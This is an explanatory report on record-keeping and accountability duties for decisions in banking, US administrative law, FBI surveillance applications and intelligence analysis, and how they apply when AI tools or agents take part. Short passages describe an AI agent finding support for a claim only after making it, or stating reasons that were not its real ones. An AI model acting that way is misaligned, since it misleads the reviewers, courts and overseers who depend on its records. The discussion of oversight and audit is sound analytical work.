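# Traceability, accountability and auditability requirements for AI in intelligence, legal and regulated decisions

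## What an organisation must be able to show about a decision

Traceability, accountability and auditability requirements set out what evidence an organisation must keep of its decisions and who must answer for them. They apply to intelligence agencies, police forces, courts, banks and public authorities, and vary by sector and country. Many are older than artificial intelligence, and their drafters assumed that a person would make the decisions. Organisations now use AI systems to search files, write drafts, rank cases and sometimes make the decision itself, so they must document a new kind of process to meet these requirements.

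Suppose a British bank runs software that monitors payments for signs of money laundering. The software raises an alert on a customer who has received several large transfers from abroad. An analyst reviews the alert, a manager agrees with the analyst, and the bank writes to tell the customer that it is closing the account. If the customer complains, whoever handles the complaint will ask what the bank decided, how it reached the decision, and who made it.

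In Britain, a bank that closes a customer's account may have to justify the decision to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. The ombudsman's guidance for firms, *Bank account closures*, lists what the bank should provide: a clear explanation of the closure, evidence for the rationale, and evidence of any legal or regulatory obligation behind it. Under the guidance, a bank may close an account if it does so without bias, treats the customer fairly and gives reasonable notice. The law now requires more. *Bank Services*, a written answer to Parliament by the Treasury minister Lucy Rigby (2025), describes new rules that lengthen the minimum notice from two months to 90 days and require a "sufficiently detailed and specific explanation", with some exceptions. The rules cover open-ended contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, according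 to the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the evidence behind UK regulations, so accounts opened before that date generally fall outside them.

### Three properties that come apart

Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back to the information, rules and steps that produced it. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. A process is auditable if someone outside it can check, from surviving evidence, what happened and whether the people involved followed the rules. People often use the three terms interchangeably, which causes trouble because an organisation can have any one of these properties without the other two.

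A bank that closes a customer's account could have traceability without auditability or accountability. Its engineers can retrieve the transfers, the rule that triggered the alert and the analyst's note. But they can also edit the database without leaving a record, so an outsider cannot tell whether the note was written on the day of the closure or the day after the complaint. If no outside body can demand the file, nobody has to answer for the decision.

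A bank can be accountable for a decision and still be unable to give the explanation it owes. For example, its head of financial crime might accept responsibility before the ombudsman, and the bank might pay compensation, but she cannot explain why the software raised the alert because the supplier has since replaced the scoring model and kept no copy of the old one.

Auditability can also exist without traceability or accountability, though this case is odder. Suppose the bank seals and dates a copy of every closure letter and every approval, then deletes the payment data after a month. An outside checker can establish that each customer got 90 days' notice and that a manager approved each closure, but nobody can trace a particular closure to the payments that prompted it. If the checker is an academic whom the bank invited in, with no power to act on the findings, the bank is still not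 accountable to anyone for the closures.

### Who answers, and to whom

Accountability is the loosest of the three terms in ordinary use. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning that scholars can test against a real arrangement. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

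Under that definition, an organisation that publishes information of its own choosing is not giving an account unless a forum can question it. Transparency helps accountability but is not enough for it. A bank that only posts its closure statistics online, for example, informs the public without answering to anyone. The forum need not punish the organisation, but consequences must be possible. Bovens chose "consequences" over "sanctions" with ombudsmen in mind, because in many countries they have no formal power to punish but still get people redress.

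The definition also raises the question of which forum an organisation must answer to. In one complaint, a bank had told the Financial Ombudsman Service in confidence why it closed an account. The ombudsman could not pass the reasons on to the customer, Mr R, and found that the bank had treated him fairly. By Bovens's test, the bank accounted for itself to the ombudsman, but Mr R had to take the result on trust. Bovens uses "the problem of many eyes" to describe the general difficulty that an organisation faces several forums at once, which want different information and judge it by different criteria.

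The reverse difficulty, the problem of many hands, matters more for AI. Many people contribute to a decision, and an outsider struggles to work out who did what. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to cope. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account. It can hold the most senior official to account and let the blame pass down the chain of command. It can hold any one member answerable for everything, which Bovens thinks is rarely defensible. Or it can judge each person by what they did. Bovens finds this last approach the most morally adequate, but it also relies most on the decision record (the documents and data that show what the organisation decided, on what basis, when and by whom), because the forum has to reconstruct each person's part.

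AI increases the number of people and organisations involved in a decision. In the bank's case, they include the supplier that built the alert software, the team that set its threshold and the analyst who accepted its output. Bovens defines an actor as a person or an organisation, so the software is not an actor, and a forum cannot penalise it. If the file names only the software as the decision-maker, the forum has nobody to question.

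### Reasons given at the time

In United States law, much of the pressure on public bodies to record their reasons comes from a dispute about shares. In 1937 the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, filed a plan of reorganisation with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. While this plan and later ones were pending, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares on the open market. The SEC found no fraud or concealment, but it refused to let the managers convert these shares into stock of the new company, as other holders could. They had to surrender them at cost plus 4 per cent interest. The SEC said that principles of fairness already established by the courts forbade such purchases.

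The managers' challenge reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The majority found no such principle in the precedents. The SEC also argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule. The majority accepted that the SEC had broad powers to deal with abuses of this kind, and that a general rule based on its experience would have presented a very different case. But the SEC had not based its order on that experience, and the order had to be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done". The Court sent the case back to the agency.

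Appeal courts affirm a lower court's correct result even when its reasoning was wrong, since sending the case back would waste time. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, points out that the U.S. Supreme Court also regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never gave. The Court held agencies to their stated reasons because Congress had entrusted the judgement to them. A court that supplied the missing reason would be making a policy choice that belonged to the agency. A court also cannot review a decision without knowing the considerations behind it.

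Justice Hugo Black dissented. He thought the SEC's grounds were already clear enough and that the majority was sending the case back for more words. He warned that demands for detailed findings could sink agencies in "a quagmire of minutiae". His objection has gained some force since, because a rule that rewards written reasons does less good when a machine can write them with almost no effort.

Courts are strict about when an agency gives its reasons for a decision. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, ended DACA, a programme that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Her only stated ground was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, after courts had found fault with this explanation, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a second memorandum that repeated the claim of illegality and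 added new grounds, including doubts about the programme's legality and a preference for judging cases one by one. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, Chief Justice John Roberts (2020) refused to consider the new grounds. An agency in that position can explain more fully the reasons it had when it acted, or it can make a new decision for new reasons and follow the procedure that a new decision requires.

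The government called this a useless formality. Roberts replied that the rule lets the people affected respond in time, spares courts from chasing a moving target, and gives some confidence that the reasons are more than a convenient position for litigation. Nor did it help that the new reasons came from the responsible official rather than her lawyers: "the problem is the timing, not the speaker." After-the-fact reasons, composed once the decision is made, may be perfectly good reasons. They may also have had nothing to do with it. (Whether the reasons a language model states for its own output are its real ones is a separate question, which researchers have tested by experiment.)

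*Chenery* applies to American federal agencies, while a private bank owes its customers only what statute, contract and its regulators require. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the administration's duty to give reasons in the right to good administration. It applies only to the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, so a national authority's duty must come from national law or other EU rules.

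### A record that left out the AI

A recent American case shows how these duties apply when officials use a chatbot. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal funder of scholarship, terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. According to Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, ran the selection. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He told it to begin its answer with yes or no and to stay within 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. ChatGPT answered "yes" for a history of the plastics industry's influence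 on city building codes.

Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet as "DEI rationales". Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, received the list without learning that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He asked DOGE to spare some of the grants, acknowledging in the same email that the decision was DOGE's, and DOGE refused. Human sign-off is a named person's formal approval of an output, by which that person takes responsibility for it. The termination letters went out under McDonald's name, but DOGE staff had typed it there and he had not made the decision.

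When the grant holders sued, the government first produced 27 documents as its record of the decision. In December 2025 McMahon found that they contained no explanation from the time of how the grants were selected, who applied the criteria, or what information they reviewed. These are almost the same questions as the bank customer's. McMahon ordered a fuller search, and the government produced about 3,700 more documents, the first to disclose the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. The prompt and the answers were already in a spreadsheet. The decision was therefore at least partly traceable for insiders who had the right file, but a court could not audit it until a judge forced the government to produce that file.

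The final judgment of May 2026 rests on other grounds, namely free speech, equal protection, and DOGE's lack of legal authority over the grants. It is therefore not a precedent for the view that a chatbot's reasons can never suffice, but it does bear on who is responsible for them. According to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), the government tried to attribute the discrimination to ChatGPT, and McMahon compared this to a comedian's character who blames the devil for her misbehaviour.

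### How much of the work the AI does

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to continue the text a user gives it (the prompt). The same prompt can produce different continuations (outputs), and suppliers often replace their models, so repeating a question a year later may not reproduce the answer that somebody relied on.

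An organisation can give such a system a smaller or larger role in a decision. In a small role, the system retrieves the customer's transfers and any earlier alerts for the analyst to read. The main danger is that it misses something, so a reviewer needs to see the search as well as the results. In a larger role, it drafts the analyst's note or the letter to the customer. The signature then shows that somebody approved the text, but not which statements that person checked against the bank's data.

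A system that recommends proposes an outcome, such as "close the account", which a person can refuse. A reviewer wants to know what else that person looked at and how often people refuse the system's recommendations. ChatGPT formally had this role in the humanities grants. The most autonomous systems decide and act. Such a system closes the account and sends the letter itself, and staff find out afterwards, if at all. Whoever started the system and set its limits then has to be accountable for the decision, and the bank has to identify that person beforehand.

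The boundaries between retrieving information, recommending and deciding are not sharp. If analysts never reject a recommendation, the system is in effect making the decisions. Even retrieval can determine the outcome of a case if the system misses the one document that would have cleared the customer.

AI agents tend towards the far end. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, choosing actions such as searches, database queries or filings as it goes. Typically a language model proposes an action, and other software executes it and adds the result to the model's next prompt. Given the bank's alert, an agent might retrieve a year of payments, look up the sender in a company register, read a news article about a person of the same name, discard it as being about someone else, compare earlier alerts and draft the closure letter. With the right permissions, it could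 also send the letter.

For a single output, the bank can give a reviewer most of what they need by keeping the prompt, the answer and the model version. An agent's final letter reveals very little about the twenty steps before it, and a mistake at the third step, such as choosing the wrong company in the register, carries through to every later step. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, about 18 per cent of runs contain at least one error. To find it, the reviewer needs a record of each action, its result and the order of events. The bank has to save some of this material during the run, because the news article may have changed by the time the customer complains. Agents also often work through an employee's account. Unless the log separates the agent's actions from the employee's, a reviewer who asks who discarded the article will find the analyst's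 user name against a step the analyst never took.

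## Recorded justification for surveillance and database searches

The scholars who lost their humanities grants could sue and have a judge order the government to produce its spreadsheet, but people under secret surveillance can rarely do the same because they do not know about it. In the United States, the FBI must ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to wiretap or search a suspected spy or terrorist. Congress created the court in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Department of Justice (DOJ) lawyers present the government's case there, and the target has no lawyer.

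Judges hear only the government's side when they approve a surveillance order under FISA or an ordinary criminal wiretap, but a criminal defendant may get to challenge the wiretap warrant later. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that FISA orders have generally not faced such challenges. FISA judges therefore depend on what the FBI tells them, and the FBI's own checks have to provide some of the scrutiny that an opposing lawyer would.

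### What goes into a Woods File

In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications from FBI counterterrorism investigations. The FBI responded in 2001 with the Woods Procedures, which are meant to make every application "scrupulously accurate".

A case agent begins an application by setting out the facts suggesting that the target is a foreign power or works for one. Once FBI supervisors and lawyers approve the request, a DOJ lawyer drafts the application with the agent's help. The agent also builds a Woods File, which must contain a supporting document for every factual assertion in the application. Under FBI policy, each should be the most authoritative document that exists. To support a claim that the target flew abroad in May, for example, an airline record is better than a colleague's email about the trip.

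The agent must also search FBI databases for any criminal investigation of the target and any sign that the target has been an FBI informant, and file the results. If the application relies on an informant, the handler must confirm the application's description of that informant's reliability.

The agent then signs a form affirming "the accuracy of each and every factual assertion" (quoted in Horowitz, 2020, *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*). The agent's supervisor reviews the file and signs the same form. Some facts are too secret for the agent's file, so a manager at headquarters verifies those under penalty of perjury. The application can go to the court only after these steps.

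An order against a US person (broadly, a citizen or permanent resident) lasts up to 90 days. To renew it, the agent must reverify every repeated fact and document any new ones. Some agents told the auditors that they checked only the new facts, because they had already checked the old ones. In one case, every renewal repeated errors from the first application.

In 2019 the inspector general examined four applications to monitor a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The applications relied partly on information from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, and exaggerated how much of it the FBI had corroborated. The agents had missed the step of showing the passage to Steele's handler, who later said he would not have approved it.

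### What the auditors found in 29 applications

The inspector general then checked whether these failures were unusual. Auditors visited eight FBI field offices and picked 29 applications about US persons from more than 700 that those offices had submitted over five years. They chose the sample by judgement, not at random, so its error rate can't be generalized to all the FBI's applications. They only compared the statements in each application with its Woods File. They did not look for support elsewhere, check what the application had left out or decide whether an error mattered.

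The FBI could produce only 25 of the 29 files. The auditors found problems in all 25, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst. The FBI did not know whether three of the four missing files had ever existed.

The court ordered the government to assess the damage. After FBI lawyers reviewed all 29 applications, the DOJ notified the court of 209 errors in 27 of them. The DOJ deemed four material, meaning they could have influenced the court's probable cause decision, but said none of the 209 had actually undermined such a decision. One material error concerned a target who had voiced support for an organisation. The application left out FBI evidence that the target had said this to provoke law enforcement officers.

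The remaining 205 errors included 38 typographical errors, 42 wrong dates and 93 statements that did not match the source document. One application stated that the target had returned from the country investigators were concerned about, but the source document named a country on a different continent. The DOJ was judging its own applications, again with no one to argue the other side, and classed this error as non-material.

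The auditors counted a further 209 statements (coincidentally the same number) that the file did not adequately support, but for which the FBI later found support in other records. The supervisor's signature certified that the supervisor had confirmed the statements from the file, which could not have been done properly in these cases. These failures did not mislead the court about the facts.

The FBI then counted its Woods Files nationwide. Of more than 7,000 applications between January 2015 and March 2020, at least 183 had files that were missing or incomplete. FBI policy had required agents to create the files but did not specify where to keep them or for how long. Some files went missing when an agent moved to another office. Some agents reused one file for each renewal and removed documents that the latest application no longer needed, so nobody could use the file to trace the earlier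 application.

Field offices rebuilt the missing files, and in November 2020 the DOJ told the court that the FBI had accounted for all of them. The DOJ did not say how many files the FBI had needed to rebuild. A rebuilt file can show that a statement has support, but not that anyone looked at that support before signing. The Supreme Court had a similar concern about the second DACA memorandum.

The auditors could say least about the supervisors. In most files the only trace of a supervisor's review was a signature. The auditors generally found no comments to the agent and no marks to show that the supervisor had traced a statement to its document. They had no way to distinguish a supervisor who had spent two days with the file from one who had signed it unread. But with more than 400 failures in 29 applications, they had serious doubts about the reviews. (Researchers have since run experiments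 on people who approve AI output without checking it.)

Later spot checks did not fill the gap. The field office knew in advance which application the reviewers would examine and had time to gather documents for it. Even so, Horowitz counted about 390 issues in reports covering 42 applications.

### The FBI's response

The FBI accepted the findings but stressed in public statements that few of the errors were material. In the first 14 applications it reassessed, it counted about 2,651 factual assertions, of which it flagged 64 and considered one material. That is an error rate of roughly 2.4 per cent, but the applications averaged about 190 assertions each, so a typical one contained four or five errors. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought the statements showed a tolerance for error that was inconsistent with the FBI's own standard.

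The FBI also pointed out that all 29 applications predated the more than 40 corrective actions its director, Christopher Wray, ordered in December 2019. Under one of the resulting reforms, the case agent has usually sworn to the application since July 2021. Before then, a headquarters manager did so, typically without detailed knowledge of the case and relying on the field office. DOJ lawyers also planned to stop giving advance notice of their reviews, and began checking a sample of applications for omissions, which the Woods Procedures do not cover.

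The inspector general wanted better evidence of the supervisor's review than a signature. He also asked the FBI to consider a check by someone outside the investigation, because people who know a case well can assume a fact has support without looking for it. The FBI and DOJ agreed with all ten of the audit's recommendations, and the inspector general closed five based on their responses.

### A reason for each search

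A Woods File supports an application about a particular target, but Section 702 of FISA, added in 2008, lets the government collect communications without applying for each target. The court approves general procedures for up to a year. Intelligence agencies then select foreigners abroad as targets and require American communications companies to hand over the targets' messages. An estimated 349,823 people or groups were targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Some targets write to Americans, so the agencies collect Americans' messages too. The FBI receives data on a small share of the targets and may search it for an American's name or phone number, but it has to justify the search.

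The FBI employee running the search must be looking for foreign intelligence information. They need specific facts that make it reasonably likely the search will find some, and they must choose terms that do not return other material unnecessarily. For a decade, FBI staff did not have to write those facts down. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes how this changed.

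In 2018 the court found that the FBI's practice violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. It also criticised the lack of written justifications. The FBI then modified its software so that staff had to give a reason before viewing the results of a search about a US person, but they could choose the reason from a drop-down list. In 2021 the court questioned whether a menu choice amounted to a written statement of facts, and the FBI switched to free text. Since September 2023 its staff have had to write the reason before running the search. Asking before the search is better because someone who already has results waiting has little incentive to conclude that the search was improper.

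Batch searches caused many of the worst violations. The software let an employee run a long list of names under one justification, so a single bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. One set of batches covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI now requires a lawyer to approve every batch in advance.

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702 in April 2024, made many of these rules law. Before searching for a US person, FBI staff must state the specific facts that justify the search, and the FBI must keep that statement with the search term, the date and the searcher's identity. A supervisor or lawyer must approve the search beforehand, unless the search could help avert a threat of death or serious injury. In practice, the FBI allows only lawyers to approve these searches. The Act also required the DOJ to audit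 each search within 180 days, a requirement due to end by 20 April 2026.

DOJ lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches from the first year under these rules and found 127 violations, a compliance rate of 98.6 per cent. In 68 cases the search itself failed the legal standard. More than half of these were typing errors, such as a mistyped phone number, where the written facts did not justify a search for what the employee entered. Only 18 searches failed because the employee had too few facts. In another 49 cases the search met the standard but nobody had obtained a lawyer's approval. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an intelligence community fact sheet, puts compliance at 98.9 per cent.

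This is a large improvement on 2021. Still, the inspector general did not examine individual searches and relied on the DOJ's judgement of which were lawful. The rate also covers only searches that FBI staff labelled as about US persons. When DOJ lawyers reviewed 10,667 searches labelled as not about US persons, they found 64 that were. Most of those 64 had not gone to a lawyer for approval.

The inspector general found that an advanced filtering tool in the FBI's main system had generated searches that the FBI did not track. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice and a critic of the programme, argued in testimony that, given such gaps, the true number of searches may be much higher.

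By the official count, FBI searches about US persons fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The Record reported that the FBI did not explain the rise in its letter to Congress. Several FBI and DOJ officials had told the inspector general they were very worried about the earlier fall, because staff might be skipping searches they should run and missing threats. A compliance rate cannot measure skipped searches or the threats missed as a result, because it counts only the searches that staff ran.

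Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing court authorisations remain valid until they expire and that the old rules still apply to them. The court reportedly approved the latest authorisation in March, and the Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to renew the programme through the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

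Civil liberties groups oppose that route and want the FBI to obtain a warrant or other court order before it searches for Americans' private communications. A judge would then review the written reason, instead of an FBI lawyer as happens now. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target. The FBI filed a little over 7,000 applications in five years, so it could not continue at or near the present scale without a much faster way to prepare them.

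### Police logs in Europe and Britain

Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, adopted in 2016, sets a lighter rule for European police forces. They must log when someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data in an automated system, but Article 25 does not require a lawyer or supervisor to approve a search beforehand. For consultations and disclosures, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, the date and time and, as far as possible, who was responsible. The data protection authority can demand to see the logs.

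The directive also does not clearly require the officer to type a reason. Its preamble says that it should be possible to establish the justification from the identity of the person who consulted the data. This may work for a detective with six open cases, since a reviewer can check whether the search fits one of them. It works much less well for an AI agent that serves a whole police force through one account.

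Britain copied the logging duty into its Data Protection Act 2018, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed part of it. Police logs no longer have to include the justification for consulting or disclosing data, though they must still include the date, the time and, as far as possible, who consulted or disclosed the data. The government argued that an officer who looks someone up for an improper reason is unlikely to record it honestly, so the entry does little to expose misuse. It also estimated that the change would save 1.5 million hours of police time a year.

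Critics, including the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, replied that the change weakens accountability for police access to personal data. The government is probably right that few officers would admit misuse in writing, but a false reason can still help an investigator, who can check whether the burglary an officer cited happened. The FBI's experience suggests that the form of the entry matters a great deal, because the court found menu choices of little use. It doesn't show how much the written reasons helped by themselves, since the FBI introduced training, lawyers' approval and penalties over the same few years.

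The time saving would also be much smaller for an AI agent, which can write a reason for each search in a moment, though those reasons may not be worth keeping.

### If an AI agent did the work

If the FBI used an AI agent to draft surveillance applications, the Woods Procedures would require the agent to link every assertion to a document that supports it. Software could block any sentence without a source, compare dates and quotations with the source documents, and recheck every fact at renewal. These checks would catch many of the errors that the auditors found.

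They would be less reliable where the agent had misread the document. A model that mistakes a provocation for sincere support could repeat the mistake when it checks its own draft. The inspector general's suggestion of an independent check therefore applies to AI as well, and a second copy of the same model is hardly independent. The agent should also save each source when it writes the sentence that relies on it. If it looks for support afterwards, it may find a document that fits a claim it originally took from elsewhere or made up.

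Even a perfect Woods File would not show what the agent had read and left out. To identify those omissions, a reviewer would need a record of the documents the agent retrieved, including any that suggested the target was innocent.

An AI agent could run as many searches in a day as the FBI recorded about US persons in a year. Before each search, it would need specific facts to justify searching that name or number, and it would have to determine correctly whether the person was a US person. One broad instruction from an analyst, such as "check everyone this man has met", could not justify all the searches, because that would recreate the batch searches that caused problems before. The agent could easily write a separate justification for each name, but a reviewer would have to check that the facts in it came from the case file and that the agent had them before it searched. The software would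 also have to count every search the agent made through its tools, including filters that people don't usually think of as searches.

A lawyer who approves a few searches a day can read the facts behind each one. With thousands a day, the lawyer would have to delay most of them or approve them without reading the facts. The FBI could limit the AI agent to the number of searches its lawyers can properly review, but it would then lose much of the speed that made the agent attractive.

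The case agent who swears to an application has the same difficulty. The FBI gave case agents this job in 2021 because they knew the facts better than a manager at headquarters. If an AI system has read the documents and chosen the facts, the case agent may know little more than that manager did. To certify the application honestly, the agent would have to check some 190 assertions against the sources, and the file would need to show which assertions the agent had checked.

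## Sourcing and responsibility rules for AI in US intelligence analysis

Policymakers ask intelligence analysts questions whose answers aren't in any document, such as whether a foreign government will close a port to American ships next spring. Analysts therefore can't meet the standard of the FBI's Woods Procedures, which require a document for every fact in a surveillance application. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the CIA, the National Security Agency and the other US intelligence agencies, instead regulates how analysts support and word their judgements. Its main rules date from 2015, when people wrote the reports. ODNI added rules on AI in December 2024 and January 2025, but in June 2026 President Donald Trump rescinded the policy that some of those AI rules relied on.

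The people an assessment describes will probably never see it, so it is checked inside government. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203, requires each agency to review its own reports. ODNI also reviews reports from across the agencies and sends its findings to Congress, and an ombuds hears from analysts who think a report is biased or politicised.

### Likelihood, assumptions and alternatives

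ICD 203 sets nine standards of analytic tradecraft. The first requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. For example, if a harbour official reports a minister's plan for a port, the analyst should state whether the official heard the minister announce it or heard about it from a colleague, how old the information is, and whether the official had a motive to mislead.

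The second standard covers uncertainty. An analyst who states how probable an event is must choose from a fixed vocabulary:

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
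| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Confidence describes how well the evidence and reasoning support a judgement, not how likely the event is. An analyst can be very confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. The same analyst can judge the port closure likely but have low confidence in that judgement, because it is based on one thin report. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

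The fixed vocabulary also makes it easier to catch the common mistake of calling an outcome likely because each step towards it is likely. Suppose the closure requires the cabinet to approve it, which is likely (say 70 per cent), and the navy then to obey, which is also likely (70 per cent if the cabinet approves). The chance of both is 49 per cent, so the analyst should call the closure a roughly even chance. Calling it "likely" would overstate the risk. People make this mistake, and a language model can easily make it too, since it can produce a fluent paragraph without multiplying the probabilities.

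Under the third standard, analysts must separate information from assumptions and judgements. "The navy moved two patrol boats to the port on 3 March" is information. "The government is preparing to close the port" is a judgement, and it may depend on the assumption that the navy takes its orders from the cabinet. When an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong.

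The fourth standard requires analysts to consider alternatives. For example, the patrol boats might be there to catch smugglers. The report should assess that explanation and identify what would make it more or less likely, such as a rise in arrests at the docks. The remaining standards concern relevance, clear argument, changes from earlier judgements, accuracy and the use of visual material.

### What the endnotes show

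Later in January 2015, ODNI issued a companion directive, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. It calls for a numbered endnote whenever the text names a source or a specific judgement depends on one. The endnote gives the source's originator, date and classification, and an identifier that lets a cleared reader find it. It also describes the source's quality, unless the main text already does.

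Analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form, which limits how they can use an AI summary. If a tool summarises forty press articles about a port and the analyst takes the date of a ship movement from the summary, the endnote should cite the newspaper article that reported the movement, so the analyst has to open that article. But if the analyst writes that press coverage turned hostile in March, based on the tool's summary of all forty articles, no single article supports the claim and the tool itself becomes a source.

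A reviewer cannot tell from the endnotes what the analyst read and set aside, and ICD 206 does not require a log of the search. ODNI wants enough sourcing for the reader to judge the evidence, without exhaustive lists, and it prohibits supplementary citations whose only purpose is to show how widely the analyst searched. This suits a policymaker with little time, but it leaves the same gap as a Woods File, and the gap is wider if software chose which forty articles out of four thousand the analyst saw.

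If an analyst cites a source that may disappear, such as a web page that may change, a phone call or a chat transcript, the agency must preserve a record of it for at least a year. For reports with a stated time horizon, such as National Intelligence Estimates, the agency must preserve the record for the length of that horizon or five years, whichever is shorter. The agency keeps the report itself, with its endnotes, as a document of record.

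A year is short compared with the time it takes to investigate an intelligence failure. The agencies completed their flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002, and the Senate Intelligence Committee published its report on the errors 21 months later, in July 2004. Such an estimate would probably qualify for the longer period today, but a routine report it drew on might not.

The sourcing rules cover only the types of report that agencies and ODNI have put on a central list, and an agency can ask for a whole type to be exempted. In a crisis, an agency can send out a report without full sourcing if it reissues the report with the endnotes within 30 days.

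### How to cite an AI tool

ODNI first required citations for AI in ICS 206-01, a standard dated 2 December 2024. It implements ICD 206 for public material, commercial data and the open-source intelligence that analysts produce from them. Federal News Network reported that the standard replaced a 2017 version that was not public. The old version did not mention AI, according to Pangea Research, which publishes guides for open-source investigators.

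According to Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, analysts who use an AI-assisted source must document the tool's name, the model version and relevant settings, measures of its performance, and the origin of its training data. They must also describe the source's credibility and limitations, as they would for a human informant.

Image recognition shows most clearly why the settings matter. Suppose a program searches satellite photographs for warships and reports anything it scores above a threshold. Its precision is the share of reported objects that really are warships, and its recall is the share of real warships that it reports. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. If the program finds no warships in a port, a reader needs to know the threshold and the recall before concluding that none were there.

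When a commercial provider passes on someone else's data, the citation should identify who created the data, where it is hosted and how the provider changed it. If a rapidly changing source helped shape the report's conclusions, the agency has to keep a record of it for at least a year from the report's date of issue.

This scheme suits language models less well than image recognition. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* gives a sample description of an AI-generated source. It names a fictional platform, TalkXYZ, and quotes the prompt, which asks for a report on Beijing's history in a formal tone with citations from *National Geographic*. The description includes what the analyst asked for, but not which model answered, when, or what it wrote. The request for citations is not evidence that the cited articles exist or support the text.

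For the port assessment, with an invented tool and invented figures, a fuller endnote might read:

> (Unclassified) SummaryTool 4.1 produced the summary on the agency network on 12 March 2026, with default settings and no web access. The prompt was "Summarise how these articles describe the government's plans for the port." The input was 40 press articles, which are stored with the output in file 0312. In an agency test of 200 summaries, 6 per cent of statements had no support in the input. The supplier does not disclose the tool's training data. The analyst compared the three statements used here with the articles.

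The saved output is more useful than the prompt, because the same prompt may produce a different summary next time. The error rate helps the reader judge how far to trust the tool, although an average over 200 summaries may be a poor guide to articles in a language the test did not include. The last sentence goes beyond the items on Zubic's list and is arguably the most useful, because it separates what the analyst checked from what the analyst accepted without checking.

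An AI agent takes too many steps for an endnote to describe, so the endnote would have to point to a log of the whole run.

The standard covers public and commercial information, so it is less clear how much detail an analyst must give readers about an AI summary of classified cables. ICD 206 still applies to such a summary, but ODNI wrote it without considering AI tools.

### Who answers for the system

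ICS 206-01 covers what goes into a report. A third directive, ICD 505, governs the AI systems. Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended. ODNI later amended it to reflect the new administration's repeal of a diversity order, but kept the provisions on audits and accountability.

ODNI's directive *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires each agency to make its AI auditable for performance and for compliance with the rules, and to audit it periodically. Each agency must track every system's provenance from development to retirement and enter each model in a central registry once ODNI has designated one. Agencies must also keep data traceable across inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable".

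How much that last phrase excuses depends on the kind of data. Nobody can reliably trace a sentence from a language model back to the training documents that produced it. But software can easily save the documents that an analyst or a search tool put in the prompt, so an agency that failed to keep them could hardly argue that keeping them was impracticable.

The agencies audit themselves, and ICD 505 requires only that their own staff can review and verify the results. This is weaker than full auditability, which requires checks by someone outside the process. ODNI's civil liberties officer does report to the director on AI oversight at least once a year. Congress also requires intelligence-wide AI policies, including on audit documentation, under a statute summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*. A director could rewrite ICD 505, but could not lawfully leave the agencies without any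 such policy.

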